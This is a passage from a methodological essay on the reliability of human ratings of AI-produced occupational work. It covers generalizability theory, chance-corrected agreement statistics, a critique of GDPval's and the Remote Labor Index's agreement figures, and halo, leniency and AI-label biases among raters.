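| Residual | Everything else, such as a lucky attempt or a distracted rater | 1.0 |

The next step is to decide what the scores are for. If the aim is to rank the systems, a strict rater does no harm, because the strictness lowers every system's score equally. Only effects that involve the system can disturb the ranking. With n(t) task instances and n(r) raters, the error in a system's average score is

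relative error = Var(system × task)/n(t) + Var(system × rater)/n(r) + Var(residual)/[n(t) × n(r)]

If the aim is to compare the scores with a fixed cut-off, strict raters and hard tasks matter as well:

absolute error = relative error + Var(task)/n(t) + Var(rater)/n(r) + Var(task × rater)/[n(t) × n(r)]

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, and both have the same form as reliability:

coefficient = Var(system) / [Var(system) + error]

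With relative error, the result is the generalizability coefficient, and with absolute error, it is the dependability coefficient.

With the invented variances, five raters and 100 task instances, the first coefficient is .81 and the second only .41. The five raters can rank the systems fairly well, but the systems' average scores depend heavily on who the five are. Using 1,000 instances instead of 100 raises the coefficients only to .83 and .42, whereas using 50 raters with 100 instances raises them to .96 and .85. Scores based on a very large number of tasks can therefore seem more reliable than they are if only a few people rate them.

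The researcher must also decide whether to treat the raters as a sample of a larger group. If five raters are a sample, their preferences among systems count as error. If only these five raters' opinions matter, those preferences are part of what the researcher wants to measure, and Var(system × rater)/n(r) moves from the error to the true variance. In the example with 100 instances, this raises the first coefficient from .81 to .98 with no new ratings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2024), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should rarely, if ever, take the second option. They would treat even the judges of the US Supreme Court as a sample, because the court's membership changes and other candidates could have sat on it. By that argument, Epoch AI's graders are a sample too, even though the organization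 judges only its own work by its own standards.

### One rater for each task instance

The calculation above requires several raters to score the same work. Mertens and colleagues report 12,078 participants and 12,078 task instances, so each participant apparently rated the five answers to just one instance. If so, each instance had a different rater.

Suppose the five answers to the hotel roster score 9, 8, 8, 9 and 7, and the five answers to the supplier memo score 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4. The memo may be the harder task, its rater may be stricter, or this rater may be strict only about memos. The scores cannot show which explanation is right. The table's variances for task, rater and task × rater therefore combine into a single total of 2.0. The system × task and system × rater variances likewise combine with the residual, for a total of 1.6.

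The first lump, which combines the task, rater and task × rater variances, could be divided in different ways that produce the same data but imply very different reliabilities. With the variances in the table, the work itself (system, task and system × task) accounts for 0.9 of the total of 3.8, so a single score has a reliability of .24 if the whole residual is rating error. If the same lump of 2.0 were instead made up of a task variance of 1.5, a rater variance of 0.2 and a task × rater variance of 0.3, the reliability would be .55. Nobody can tell from the study's 60,845 ratings which division is closer to the truth. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that estimating reliability between raters takes at least two raters for the same work, and they recommend three for an accurate estimate. A researcher can collect these extra ratings for just part of the sample.

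The study's overall averages are precise because it has so many raters that the strict and lenient ones largely cancel out. Even if each rater's five verdicts were identical, leaving only 12,078 independent verdicts, the 60% acceptance rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The 60% is therefore precise despite the low reliability of individual scores, which is a good reason to distrust the verdict on any one answer.

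Comparisons between models are further protected from differences in raters' strictness because each participant rated five models. A strict rater may give two answers a 5 and a 7, and a lenient one may give them a 7 and a 9, but both put the second answer two points ahead. Some of this protection is lost when the researchers convert the scores into verdicts. With the cut-off at 7, the strict rater accepts only the second answer, while the lenient rater accepts both.

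Averaging can't remove strictness that a whole group of raters shares. The acceptance rate for repair work was about 19 percentage points higher than for legal work. With roughly 184 and 120 participants, this gap is too large to be an accident of who took part. But people with experience in each field rated that field's work, so the models may be worse at legal tasks, or lawyers may be harder to please than mechanics. Adding more raters from both fields would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't separate these two explanations.

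The relationship between task length and acceptance rate has a similar weakness. The person who scored the answers also estimated how long the task would take, nearly always after seeing the answers. An exacting worker may give both longer time estimates and lower scores, which would make longer tasks look harder for AI than they are. Mertens and colleagues controlled for participants' age, education, income and other characteristics, though not for how exacting they were, and the slope of their curve changed only from −0.27 to −0.24. Adding controls for occupation brought it to −0.17.

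Mertens and colleagues also considered whether errors in the time estimates could have hidden a much steeper slope, such as the −1.08 in an earlier study of research and software tasks. In their simulation, hiding such a slope required estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. But they assumed that errors in the time estimates are unrelated to the scores, which is doubtful when the same person provides both.

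Random error can also distort an acceptance rate, however many single ratings it is based on. Suppose that every deliverable deserves a 6.5, just below the cut-off of 7, and that raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About 31% of the deliverables will be accepted, although none should be. If every deliverable deserves a 7.5, about 69% will be accepted instead of 100%. The average score would be correct in both cases because errors in either direction cancel out, but they don't cancel out in the acceptance rate when most of the work lies on one side of the cut-off. Collecting more single ratings would only estimate the 31% or 69% more precisely, whereas averaging several raters' scores for each deliverable before applying the cut-off would bring the rate closer to the correct one.

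### Raters who overlap only in part

Many rating projects fall between having everyone rate everything and giving each rater a separate piece of work. Three buyers may rate the first memo, two of them may also rate the second, and a new buyer may join for the third. Putka, Le and colleagues (2008), in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research*, showed that this partial overlap causes problems for the usual ways of estimating reliability. An ordinary correlation needs one column of scores from "rater 1" and another from "rater 2", but here "rater 1" can be a different person from one row to the next.

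Their solution, G(q,k), includes only as much of the variance between raters as the lack of overlap lets through:

G(q,k) = Var(work) / [Var(work) + q × Var(rater) + Var(work × rater)/k]

Here k is the number of raters per deliverable, and Var(work × rater) includes the residual. If every deliverable has k raters and two deliverables share c of them on average, then q = (1 − c/k)/k. The raters' general strictness counts in full when deliverables share no raters (q = 1/k) and drops out when they share all of them (q = 0), since it then affects all deliverables equally.

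Suppose two people rate each memo, and the variance is 2 between memos, 1 between raters and 1 for the remainder. The reliability coefficient G(q,k) is .80 if the same two people rate all the memos, .73 if any two memos share one rater, and .67 if they share none. In simulations, Putka and colleagues found their estimator at least as precise as the traditional ones under every condition they tried. Its advantage was greatest when the raters overlapped a lot and differed greatly in strictness.

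These coefficients apply to ranking the memos. When the memos are judged against a fixed cut-off, all of Var(rater)/k counts as error regardless of overlap, so the coefficient is .67 in all three cases. Overlap is still useful because researchers can use it to estimate how much raters differ in strictness and adjust the scores. With a single rater per deliverable, as in the study by Mertens and colleagues, G(q,k) cannot be estimated.

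### From employees to single deliverables

The reliability of one rating of AI work could plausibly be lower or higher than .52 or .65. In ratings of 9,975 employees in 79 organizations, Rothstein (1990) found that supervisors agree more the longer they have known an employee. Reliability correlated with the logarithm of months acquainted at .73 for one type of rating and .65 for another, and the relationship was strongest in the first year. A rater of AI work spends only minutes or hours with a deliverable. If supervisors need months because they learn little from each observation, a rating of a single memo may be less reliable than a rating of an employee.

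Supervisors may also need months to agree because at first they have seen different things. For example, only one of them may have been there when the employee lost a client. Raters who all read the same two-page memo don't have this cause of disagreement, so ratings of a deliverable could be more reliable. But supervisors can also discuss an employee and hear the same gossip, which may make their scores more alike. Raters who work separately and don't know who wrote the memo don't share these influences.

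Ratings are also less reliable when the work being rated varies less in quality. Companies have already rejected many weak applicants and dismissed some weak employees, which narrows the range. The answers of the 41 models in the study by Mertens and colleagues probably vary more than employees' work, while those of two leading models from the same month would vary less.

A supervisor's rating sums up months of work on many tasks. In generalizability theory, this means it averages over a large n(t), so the employee's good and bad days have little effect on it. A rating of a memo covers only one attempt at one task instance, even if many buyers contribute to it.

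## Measuring agreement between raters

Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement between GDPval's human graders, compared with 94.4% for the Remote Labor Index. The two percentages count different things, so they don't show that the Remote Labor Index's freelance evaluators were more consistent. Even raters who ignored the work would agree fairly often. Many studies publish no agreement figure. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of AI models as raters, cites a survey of 135 papers on machine-generated text in which only 18% analyzed agreement.

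### Counting matches

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match. It measures how often a second rater would give the same verdict, and it depends on what counts as a match. In the earlier table of ten memos, raters B and C agree 0% of the time if a match means the same score, 100% if it means scores within one point of each other, and 80% if it means the same verdict with a cut-off of 7.

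Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compared AI work with a freelancer's. They also compared pairs of AI deliverables, and could prefer either one or call them equal. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the projects, report 56.9% agreement on these comparisons between AI deliverables and a 5.9% chance that two evaluators preferred opposite deliverables. If both figures are shares of pairs of votes, then in the other 37.2% one evaluator had a preference and the other called the deliverables equal. GDPval's measure gives half credit for such pairs, so the same votes would score 56.9% + 18.6% = 75.5%.

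### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement P(o) with the agreement P(e) that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = [P(o) − P(e)] / [1 − P(e)]

P(e) is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall shares of verdicts but assigned them without looking at the work. B accepts two of the five memos and C accepts three, so they would both accept a memo 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time and both reject it 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. P(e) is then .48, and κ = (.80 − .48)/.52 = .62. Rater A rejects all five memos and agrees with C on two of them, the same rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

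On a nine-point scale, plain kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 1 against a 9. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account:

κ(w) = 1 − D(o)/D(e)

D(o) is the average disagreement between the two raters' scores for the same deliverable, and D(e) is the average disagreement when the analyst pairs their scores at random. B and C differ by 1 point on every memo and by 1.8 points on average in random pairs, which gives a weighted kappa of .44. Many analysts square the differences before averaging them, which leaves D(o) at 1 but raises D(e) to 5 and the weighted kappa to .80. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights.

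Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − D(o)/D(e), but its D(e) is calculated from the pooled scores of all raters. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with any measure of distance that suits the scale. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer it to kappa for these reasons, and give 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. Because alpha doesn't need a fixed "rater 1" and "rater 2", it suits projects in which different people rate different deliverables.

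### Agreement on scores

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, uses the variances from generalizability theory. For a single rater, when all raters score the same deliverables, its two main versions are

ICC(consistency) = Var(work) / [Var(work) + Var(residual)]

ICC(agreement) = Var(work) / [Var(work) + Var(rater) + Var(residual)]

Here the residual includes each rater's particular reactions to individual deliverables. As with relative and absolute error, only the agreement version counts differences in strictness between raters as error, so it is the right choice when scores are compared with a fixed cut-off.

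All the statistics so far describe a batch of deliverables. The within-group index r(wg) describes how closely raters concur about a single one:

r(wg) = 1 − s²/σ²

The numerator s² is the variance of the raters' scores for that deliverable, and σ² is the variance the scores would have if the raters picked every point on the scale equally often. For a scale with A points, σ² = (A² − 1)/12, or 6.67 on a nine-point scale. Raters A, B and C gave the supplier memo 5, 7 and 8. The variance of these scores is 2.33, so r(wg) is .65.

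The next table applies these statistics to the ten memos.

| Statistic | Raters A, B, C | Raters D, E, F |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores, average over pairs of raters | 0% | 33% |
| Same verdict with the cut-off at 7, average over pairs | 60% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | .39 | −.30 |
| ICC(consistency) | 1.00 | below 0 |
| ICC(agreement) | .52 | below 0 |
| r(wg), the same for every memo in the group | .65 | .95 |

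For D, E and F, alpha and the ICC fall below zero because their memos are nearly equal in quality. The r(wg) of .95 overstates agreement because it is calculated as if raters scoring at random would use the whole scale, and few would. If such raters used only scores from 6 to 9, σ² would fall to 1.25 and r(wg) to .73.

### GDPval's 70.8%

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each grader's verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. Agreement is the mean of 1 − |H1 − H2| over pairs of graders who judged the same deliverable. If one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, the pair counts as half an agreement, so the 70.8% agreement is not the share of pairs with the same verdict. A grader who called every comparison a tie would have at least 50% agreement with any other grader.

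The paper gives no chance-corrected figure, but invented shares of verdicts allow a rough estimate. Suppose graders prefer the AI deliverable in 35% of comparisons, call a tie in 12% and prefer the professional's in 53%. The AI then wins or ties 47% of the time, close to the best model in the 2025 paper. For two graders who assign these verdicts at random, the average disagreement is

D(e) = 2 × (.35 × .53 × 1 + .35 × .12 × .5 + .12 × .53 × .5) = .477

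Chance agreement is therefore about 52%, and weighted kappa is (.708 − .523)/.477 = .39. This means the graders' agreement was about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

The true value may be lower, because the 70.8% average includes weaker models, which lost more often. With shares of 25%, 10% and 65%, chance agreement would be 58.5% and kappa .30. For comparison, Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a set of news summaries on which experts reached a kappa of .41 in the first round of rating and .71 in the second.

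A separate exercise in the GDPval paper gave a similar result. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of the new ratings judged GPT-5's work better than the human's. That figure would have been around 39%, GPT-5's overall win rate, if the new ratings were unrelated to the originals, and 0% if graders always agreed. The observed 23% is about two-fifths of the way from 39% to 0%. The closeness of that fraction to .39 is partly luck, because the second group answered a different question. The option for preferring GPT-5's work was also worded as a disagreement with the original grader, which may have discouraged some of them from choosing it.

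Patwardhan and colleagues explain that kappa and alpha are "less directly applicable" because their graders gave ordinal (ordered) scores. This is a fair objection to plain kappa, which would count a disagreement between a win and a tie the same as one between a win and a loss. But weighted kappa exists for ordered scores, and alpha can handle them too. Haldar and Hockenmaier used alpha with ordinal distances on the same kind of verdicts, in which raters preferred one of two chatbots or called a tie. Their method could be applied to GDPval's existing grades.

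Correcting for chance would also help to explain why graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, which is plausible, but chance agreement also rises as verdicts become more one-sided. If a model wins 12.5% of comparisons and there are no ties, two graders who pick winners at random at that rate agree 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that wins half.

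Random error distorts a win rate much as it distorts an acceptance rate. If a fifth of verdicts are coin flips, a model that should win 10% of comparisons will win 18%, and one that should win 90% will win only 82%. Random error therefore makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

The 94.4% agreement figure comes from the original evaluation of six AI agents, whose automation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. With the final instructions, agreement was 94.4%. In describing the evaluation, they don't specify whether this is the share of pairs of evaluators who agreed or the share of deliverables on which all three agreed, and they don't give separate figures for the six agents.

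Suppose two evaluators each pass 2.5% of projects at random. They both fail a project 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of the time and both pass it 0.06% of the time, so they agree on 95% of projects. Two evaluators who rejected every project without reviewing it would agree on 100%. So neither the 94.4% agreement nor the 85% threshold is evidence that the evaluators could recognize good work.

The evaluators may still have agreed more often than chance would predict, because the 2.5% pass rate is based on majority verdicts, and a single evaluator may pass more projects than the majority does. If 5.6% of pairs of ratings disagreed, the evaluators must have passed at least 2.8% of deliverables on average, because one of the two ratings in every disagreement is a pass.

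An invented set of 1,000 deliverables, each with three evaluators, reproduces the published figures:

| Votes to pass | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 13 |
| 2 of 3 | 12 |
| 1 of 3 | 72 |
| 0 of 3 | 903 |

The majority passes 25 deliverables, or 2.5%, and 94.4% of pairs of votes agree. But 4.5% of individual votes are passes, which lowers chance agreement to 91.4% and gives a kappa of .35. Other splits with the same majority pass rate and the same agreement give kappas from .20 to .44. If 94.4% is instead the share of unanimous verdicts, kappa ranges from .29 to .55. The evaluators may therefore have been no more consistent than GDPval's graders, even though their percentage agreement was more than 20 points higher.

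The researchers' checks of the verdicts are better evidence than the 94.4% agreement rate. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that evaluators had passed. Two of the authors also re-judged AI deliverables from 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. With no errors in 50 cases, the error rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If evaluators had missed good work in 5.8% of all cases, an agent with a measured automation rate of 2.5% would have a true rate of 8.3%. The checks make a much higher rate unlikely, although the authors probably shared the evaluators' idea of what a reasonable client wants.

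Chance agreement is much lower for newer systems because they pass more often. At Claude Fable 5's pass rate of 15.8%, two evaluators who pass projects at random agree about 73% of the time. Chance agreement is about the same at the 16.1% first reported. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that the earlier figure came from 35 passes in 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation before all 240 were finished.

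An agreement of 94.4% would be impressive for Fable 5, since it would mean a kappa of about .8, but nobody has published an agreement figure for it. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still shows the 94.4% on the same page as the new scores. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. A rising pass rate alone would cause some of that fall. If kappa stayed at .35 while the pass rate rose to 15.8%, agreement would drop to about 83%.

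### Kappa when passes are rare

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low even for careful raters when nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of deliverables correctly, whether the work is good or bad, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of deliverables whatever share of them is good, but their kappa varies widely with that share.

| Deliverables that deserve to pass | Deliverables one rater passes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
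|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | .81 |
| 16% | 19.4% | 90.5% | 68.7% | .70 |
| 2.5% | 7.3% | 90.5% | 86.6% | .29 |

Critics conclude that kappa penalizes raters for the material they happened to receive. The same raters produced the kappas of .29 and .81 here, so the lower value doesn't show less skill. Because kappa depends on the material, comparing kappas between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show which study had better raters.

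Still, the low kappa is a useful warning that many passes may be wrong. When 2.5% of deliverables deserve to pass, only a third of those a rater passes are good, because there are so many bad deliverables that those passed by mistake outnumber the good ones passed correctly. The rater also passes 7.3% of deliverables, almost three times the true rate. An automation rate is a count of passes, so these mistakes affect it far more than the 90.5% agreement suggests. Auditing every pass can catch them.

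A more serious problem is that kappa is unstable when raters pass only a few projects. If two raters each pass six of 240 projects and have three of them in common, kappa is .49. With two in common it is .32, and with four it is .66, so one project can change the result from poor to fairly good agreement.

Researchers can avoid much of this by reporting agreement on passes and failures separately. If both raters pass a deliverables and disagree on d, then

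agreement on passes = 2a / (2a + d)

The formula for failures is the same, with the number that both raters fail in place of a. For the raters in the last row of the table, agreement is 34% on passes and 95% on failures, so a second rater would usually confirm a failure and usually overturn a pass. A paper could report the counts behind these percentages in one line, and readers could calculate any of the other statistics from them.

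### Mistakes and defensible differences

Better statistics still don't show whether Rater A gave the supplier memo a 5 because of a wrong total that B and C missed, or only because of where the recommendation appears. In the second case, all three scores may be reasonable. The scale doesn't specify whether moving one paragraph counts as an edit, so it's unclear whether a manager could use the memo "without edits".

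When a question has several defensible answers, raters who must choose only one can give different answers even though they hold the same opinion. For example, two raters may both consider "usable" and "needs edits" defensible verdicts on a memo. If one picks "usable" and the other picks "needs edits", their answers count as a disagreement. Researchers can detect such cases by asking raters to mark every verdict they consider defensible, as well as the one they would choose.

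The additional answers can change the result considerably. Suppose 60% of buyers call the memo usable when they have to choose. Let β be the share of the remaining buyers who would also consider "usable" defensible. The share of all buyers who find it defensible is then

.60 + β × .40

If β is 0, the share stays at 60%. If β is 0.3, it is 72%, and if β is 1, every buyer could accept the memo. The forced choices are identical in all three cases, so any agreement statistic calculated from them is also the same.

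Researchers can collect both kinds of answer for only a small sample of deliverables, estimate β from it and apply the estimate to the rest, if the sample resembles the rest. β may differ between memos and rosters, or between buyers and lawyers, so using one estimate for all occupations would be risky. Where only forced choices exist, recording the 60–40 split preserves more information than recording the majority verdict as the correct answer. This matters most when researchers use human verdicts to test AI models as raters, because a model that picks the minority's answer may not be wrong.

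Clearer instructions can remove some ambiguity before rating starts. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to allow a "zone of acceptable error", meaning that if the freelancer's work had minor flaws or lacked a non-critical part, they should not penalize similar omissions in the AI's work. They also told evaluators to fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the deliverable unusable. Such rules make verdicts more uniform, partly by settling in advance what clients might have disagreed about. If many real clients would be less forgiving than these rules, the evaluators will agree with one another but be too generous.

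Asking raters for every defensible verdict doesn't expose plain mistakes either. A buyer who overlooks the wrong total may confidently mark "usable" as the only defensible verdict. Written reasons are more helpful, and both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index required evaluators to provide them. Researchers could show raters who disagree each other's reasons and ask them to judge again. B and C would presumably withdraw their 7 and 8 once they saw the wrong total. If they learned only that A wanted the recommendation on the first page, they might well keep their scores, and the study should then report that buyers differ.

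## Halo, leniency and other consistent rating errors

An attractive price table could lead buyers B and C to overlook the same wrong total in the supplier memo. Psychologists have studied several such errors, which push ratings in the same direction each time and so don't cancel out.

The best-known of these errors is the **halo** error, named by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he examined how army officers had rated their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. In three officers' ratings, physique correlated on average at .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike considered such correlations too high and too even to describe the men accurately. An officer who thought well of a man apparently gave him higher scores for every quality, as if a halo surrounded him.

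### How an impression spreads

Three mechanisms could produce Thorndike's correlations. A buyer who likes the supplier memo overall may score it higher on accuracy, completeness and clarity. One striking feature, such as the price table, may raise the other scores directly. Or the buyer may not distinguish accuracy from completeness and so give both the same score. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, set up rating conditions meant to favor each mechanism. The overall impression affected scores even in the conditions designed to favor the other two, and they concluded that halo is a single phenomenon in which a general impression influences specific ratings. If they are right, defining each quality more clearly on the rating form will only partly reduce halo.

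A general impression can even alter judgments of things that people see for themselves. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other, and showed each of 118 students one of them. Their liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students also found his appearance appealing after the warm interview and irritating after the cold one. Another 34 students watched without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both interviews, so the difference in the first group's ratings came from what he said.

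Most of the students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This is a reason to be cautious about the written justifications that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index collected. A grader may sincerely write that one report is more accurate even though they reacted mainly to its layout.

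Halo also affects ratings of finished work. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay higher if they believed an attractive woman had written it than if they believed an unattractive woman had. The effect was especially large when the essay was poor.

### True and illusory halo

Two scores may be highly correlated because the qualities they measure are correlated in the work itself. Someone who adds up the prices carefully probably also checks the delivery dates, so accurate memos may also be more complete. Cooper (1981) distinguished this real correlation, **true halo**, from the **illusory halo** that raters add. He attributed part of the illusory halo to raters' beliefs about which qualities go together.

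*Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) describes how Cooper tested whether people's beliefs about which qualities go together shape their ratings, using videotaped performances that experts had already scored. The pattern of correlations in people's ratings resembled those beliefs (r = .55), but it resembled the pattern in the experts' scores much more (r = .89), so the raters had mostly gone by what they saw. However, they rated each tape immediately, and researchers find that such beliefs influence ratings most when people rate from memory or know little about the job. Raters of AI work don't have to rely on memory, but limited job knowledge could be a problem in the study by Mertens and colleagues, which required only six months of experience.

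Cooper also discussed a puzzling finding from a number of studies, that raters whose scores showed more halo were slightly more accurate. A rater who believes that careful people are careful in everything will often be right, and the belief then makes up for details the rater missed. In an experiment, Tallarigo found that higher correlations among a rater's scores went with better accuracy on two measures. But the further those correlations were from the true ones, in either direction, the less accurate the rater was on the same measures. Halo is therefore harmful when it makes the correlations differ from the true ones, and a researcher can't tell from the ratings alone how much they differ.

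Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, concluded that every major element of the traditional view of halo was wrong or problematic, including the assumptions that it is common and that it does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo to judge ratings in applied research. Their distrust of these measures is supported by an earlier study, reported in *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of scale. One common measure showed less halo on the first kind, two others showed less on the second, and a fourth showed no difference.

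Researchers can't correct for halo error by measuring it once for each rater and subtracting it from later scores. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) reports a laboratory study in which a rater's halo error on one occasion barely predicted their error on the next if the people rated, or even just their behavior, had changed. The stability coefficients averaged about .2.

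### Crossing raters with qualities

A better approach is to have several raters score the same deliverables on several qualities. Suppose that a rater's score for quality q of a memo is

X = T(q) + H + E

T(q) is the memo's true score on that quality, H is the rater's own overall impression of the memo, which affects all of the rater's scores for it, and E is random error. Two scores for the memo share H only if the same rater gave them. In the invented example below, T has a variance of 1 for both accuracy and clarity, the covariance between the two true scores is 0.5, and H and E each have a variance of 0.5. Every score then has a variance of 2.

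| Scores compared | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and clarity, same rater | 0.5 + 0.5 | .50 |
| Accuracy, two raters | 1 | .50 |
| Accuracy from one rater, clarity from another | 0.5 | .25 |

The true correlation between accuracy and clarity is the last correlation divided by the one above it, .25/.50 = .50. A researcher who had only one rater and corrected that rater's scores only for random error would get (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = .67, which is a third too high.

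*Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) pooled 90 years of studies of real job ratings and estimated that halo inflates the correlations between aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors rate and by 63% when peers do. After halo and three other sources of error were removed, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, so employees who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the rest. These results give some support to both sides of the older dispute, because illusory halo and true halo are both substantial.

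Hoffman and colleagues' data show a more extreme version of the pattern. One rater's scores for different aspects correlated at .81, while different raters' scores for the same aspect correlated at .21. Some of that gap may not be rating error, because a boss and a subordinate see different sides of a manager. The method should work better for deliverables, which every rater can see in full.

This method detects only impressions peculiar to one rater. If an attractive table impresses every buyer, the method counts the shared part of their impressions as true halo. To find a shared halo, researchers have to change how the table looks while keeping its facts the same.

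### Whether polish passes for accuracy

Raters have some reason to trust polish in human work, because a person who takes trouble over the layout of a memo has often taken trouble over the numbers. This inference may fail for AI models, which can produce a polished layout very easily. In GDPval, the model with the best-looking files, Claude Opus 4.1, was not the most accurate, which hints at this problem. GDPval also found that GPT-5 did better on plain-text tasks and Claude on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, although the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations from the others.

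Halo may be at its worst when polish and accuracy are only weakly correlated. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) reports an experiment in which people watched sets of videotapes where the true correlations between aspects of performance varied widely. It concludes that raters overestimate these correlations only when the true ones are small. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, instead found that the size of the error was unrelated to the true correlation. On either finding, raters would not fully adapt to a weak correlation between polish and accuracy.

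We can't tell from GDPval's data how much this matters. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, unlike the other three models they analyzed. But each deliverable received at most one label, so a report that was both badly formatted and wrong was counted under only one of those problems. The graders may also have been mistaken about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

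The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points is more informative, though still ambiguous. Before the change, stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. With the new prompt, the black squares disappeared and the PowerPoint figure fell to 64%. The prompt also told the model to rigorously check its work for correctness and to avoid wordiness, so some of the five points may reflect better content.

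A cleaner test would use four versions of the supplier memo, combining a plain or polished layout with a right or wrong total. Each buyer would read only one version and score its accuracy separately from its appearance. Both versions with the wrong total contain the same error, so if the polished one scored higher on accuracy, the difference would be halo. A higher overall score would be harder to interpret, since buyers may reasonably value a clear layout. Researchers could test length in the same way, by adding paragraphs that contain no new information. The 700-word limit in the study by Mertens and colleagues at least restricted how much length alone could impress a rater.

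### When raters know or suspect that AI did the work

Researchers have tested labels more directly, usually by telling some people that AI made something and comparing their ratings with those of people told otherwise. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labeled as AI-made.

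AI labels affect judgments of fact as well as taste. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered labeled content less accurate, but the labels had few broader effects. Expectations may also raise a model's ratings. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect what they expected more than how the models performed. AI models used as raters also react to labels. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), all of them scored research papers lower when a statement named an AI as the author, but not when it mentioned AI help with writing.

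One reason for the penalty may be that people judge quality partly by apparent effort, and they infer from the label that the work took seconds. *Know Your Author* (2026) uses a design that would suit occupational tasks well. One AI system wrote two short stories, and the researchers labeled them at random as written by a human, written by AI, or not at all. The text is always identical, so any difference in ratings must come from the label. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) instead asked the same readers for their impressions of an author before and after telling them that AI had written or edited part of the text. That approach needs fewer readers, but they can easily guess what the researchers are testing.

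Neither Mertens and colleagues nor Patwardhan and colleagues labeled the AI work, so the penalty can affect their results only if raters suspected that the work came from AI. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, all five answers that a rater saw came from AI models. A rater who suspected this might mark all five down, which would lower the acceptance rate but leave the ranking of models mostly intact. A GDPval grader, by contrast, compared AI work with a professional's and could penalize the AI file alone if they recognized it. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, distrust of AI text arises particularly in such mixed settings, where people believe that some of the material comes from AI and some does not.

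Asking graders afterward which file they thought AI had made would not reliably show whether that belief affected their ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the artworks they like to human artists, whatever the real source. If graders do the same, the files they believe to be AI work will have lower ratings even if their suspicions had no effect on the ratings. Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem. Another option is to remove the giveaways that Patwardhan and colleagues noticed, such as em dashes, from half of the files and see whether the win rate changes.

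Raters may overrate AI work because it is polished, or underrate it because they are suspicious of AI. Nobody has measured both biases on the same occupational tasks, so there is no basis for assuming they cancel out.

### Leniency and the purpose of a rating

Leniency tends to raise a rater's scores across the board, and severity tends to lower them. The editorial *Rater effects* reports that researchers generally consider this the most pervasive and damaging rater error. It is also hard to recognize. Many studies have called ratings lenient if their average is above the middle of the scale. By that rule, the raters in the study by Mertens and colleagues were lenient, because they gave AI answers an average score of 6.92 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. But Saal and colleagues point out that the rule assumes average performance belongs at the midpoint, while employers select and train staff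 to perform better than that. The high average may therefore mean that the AI answers were good.

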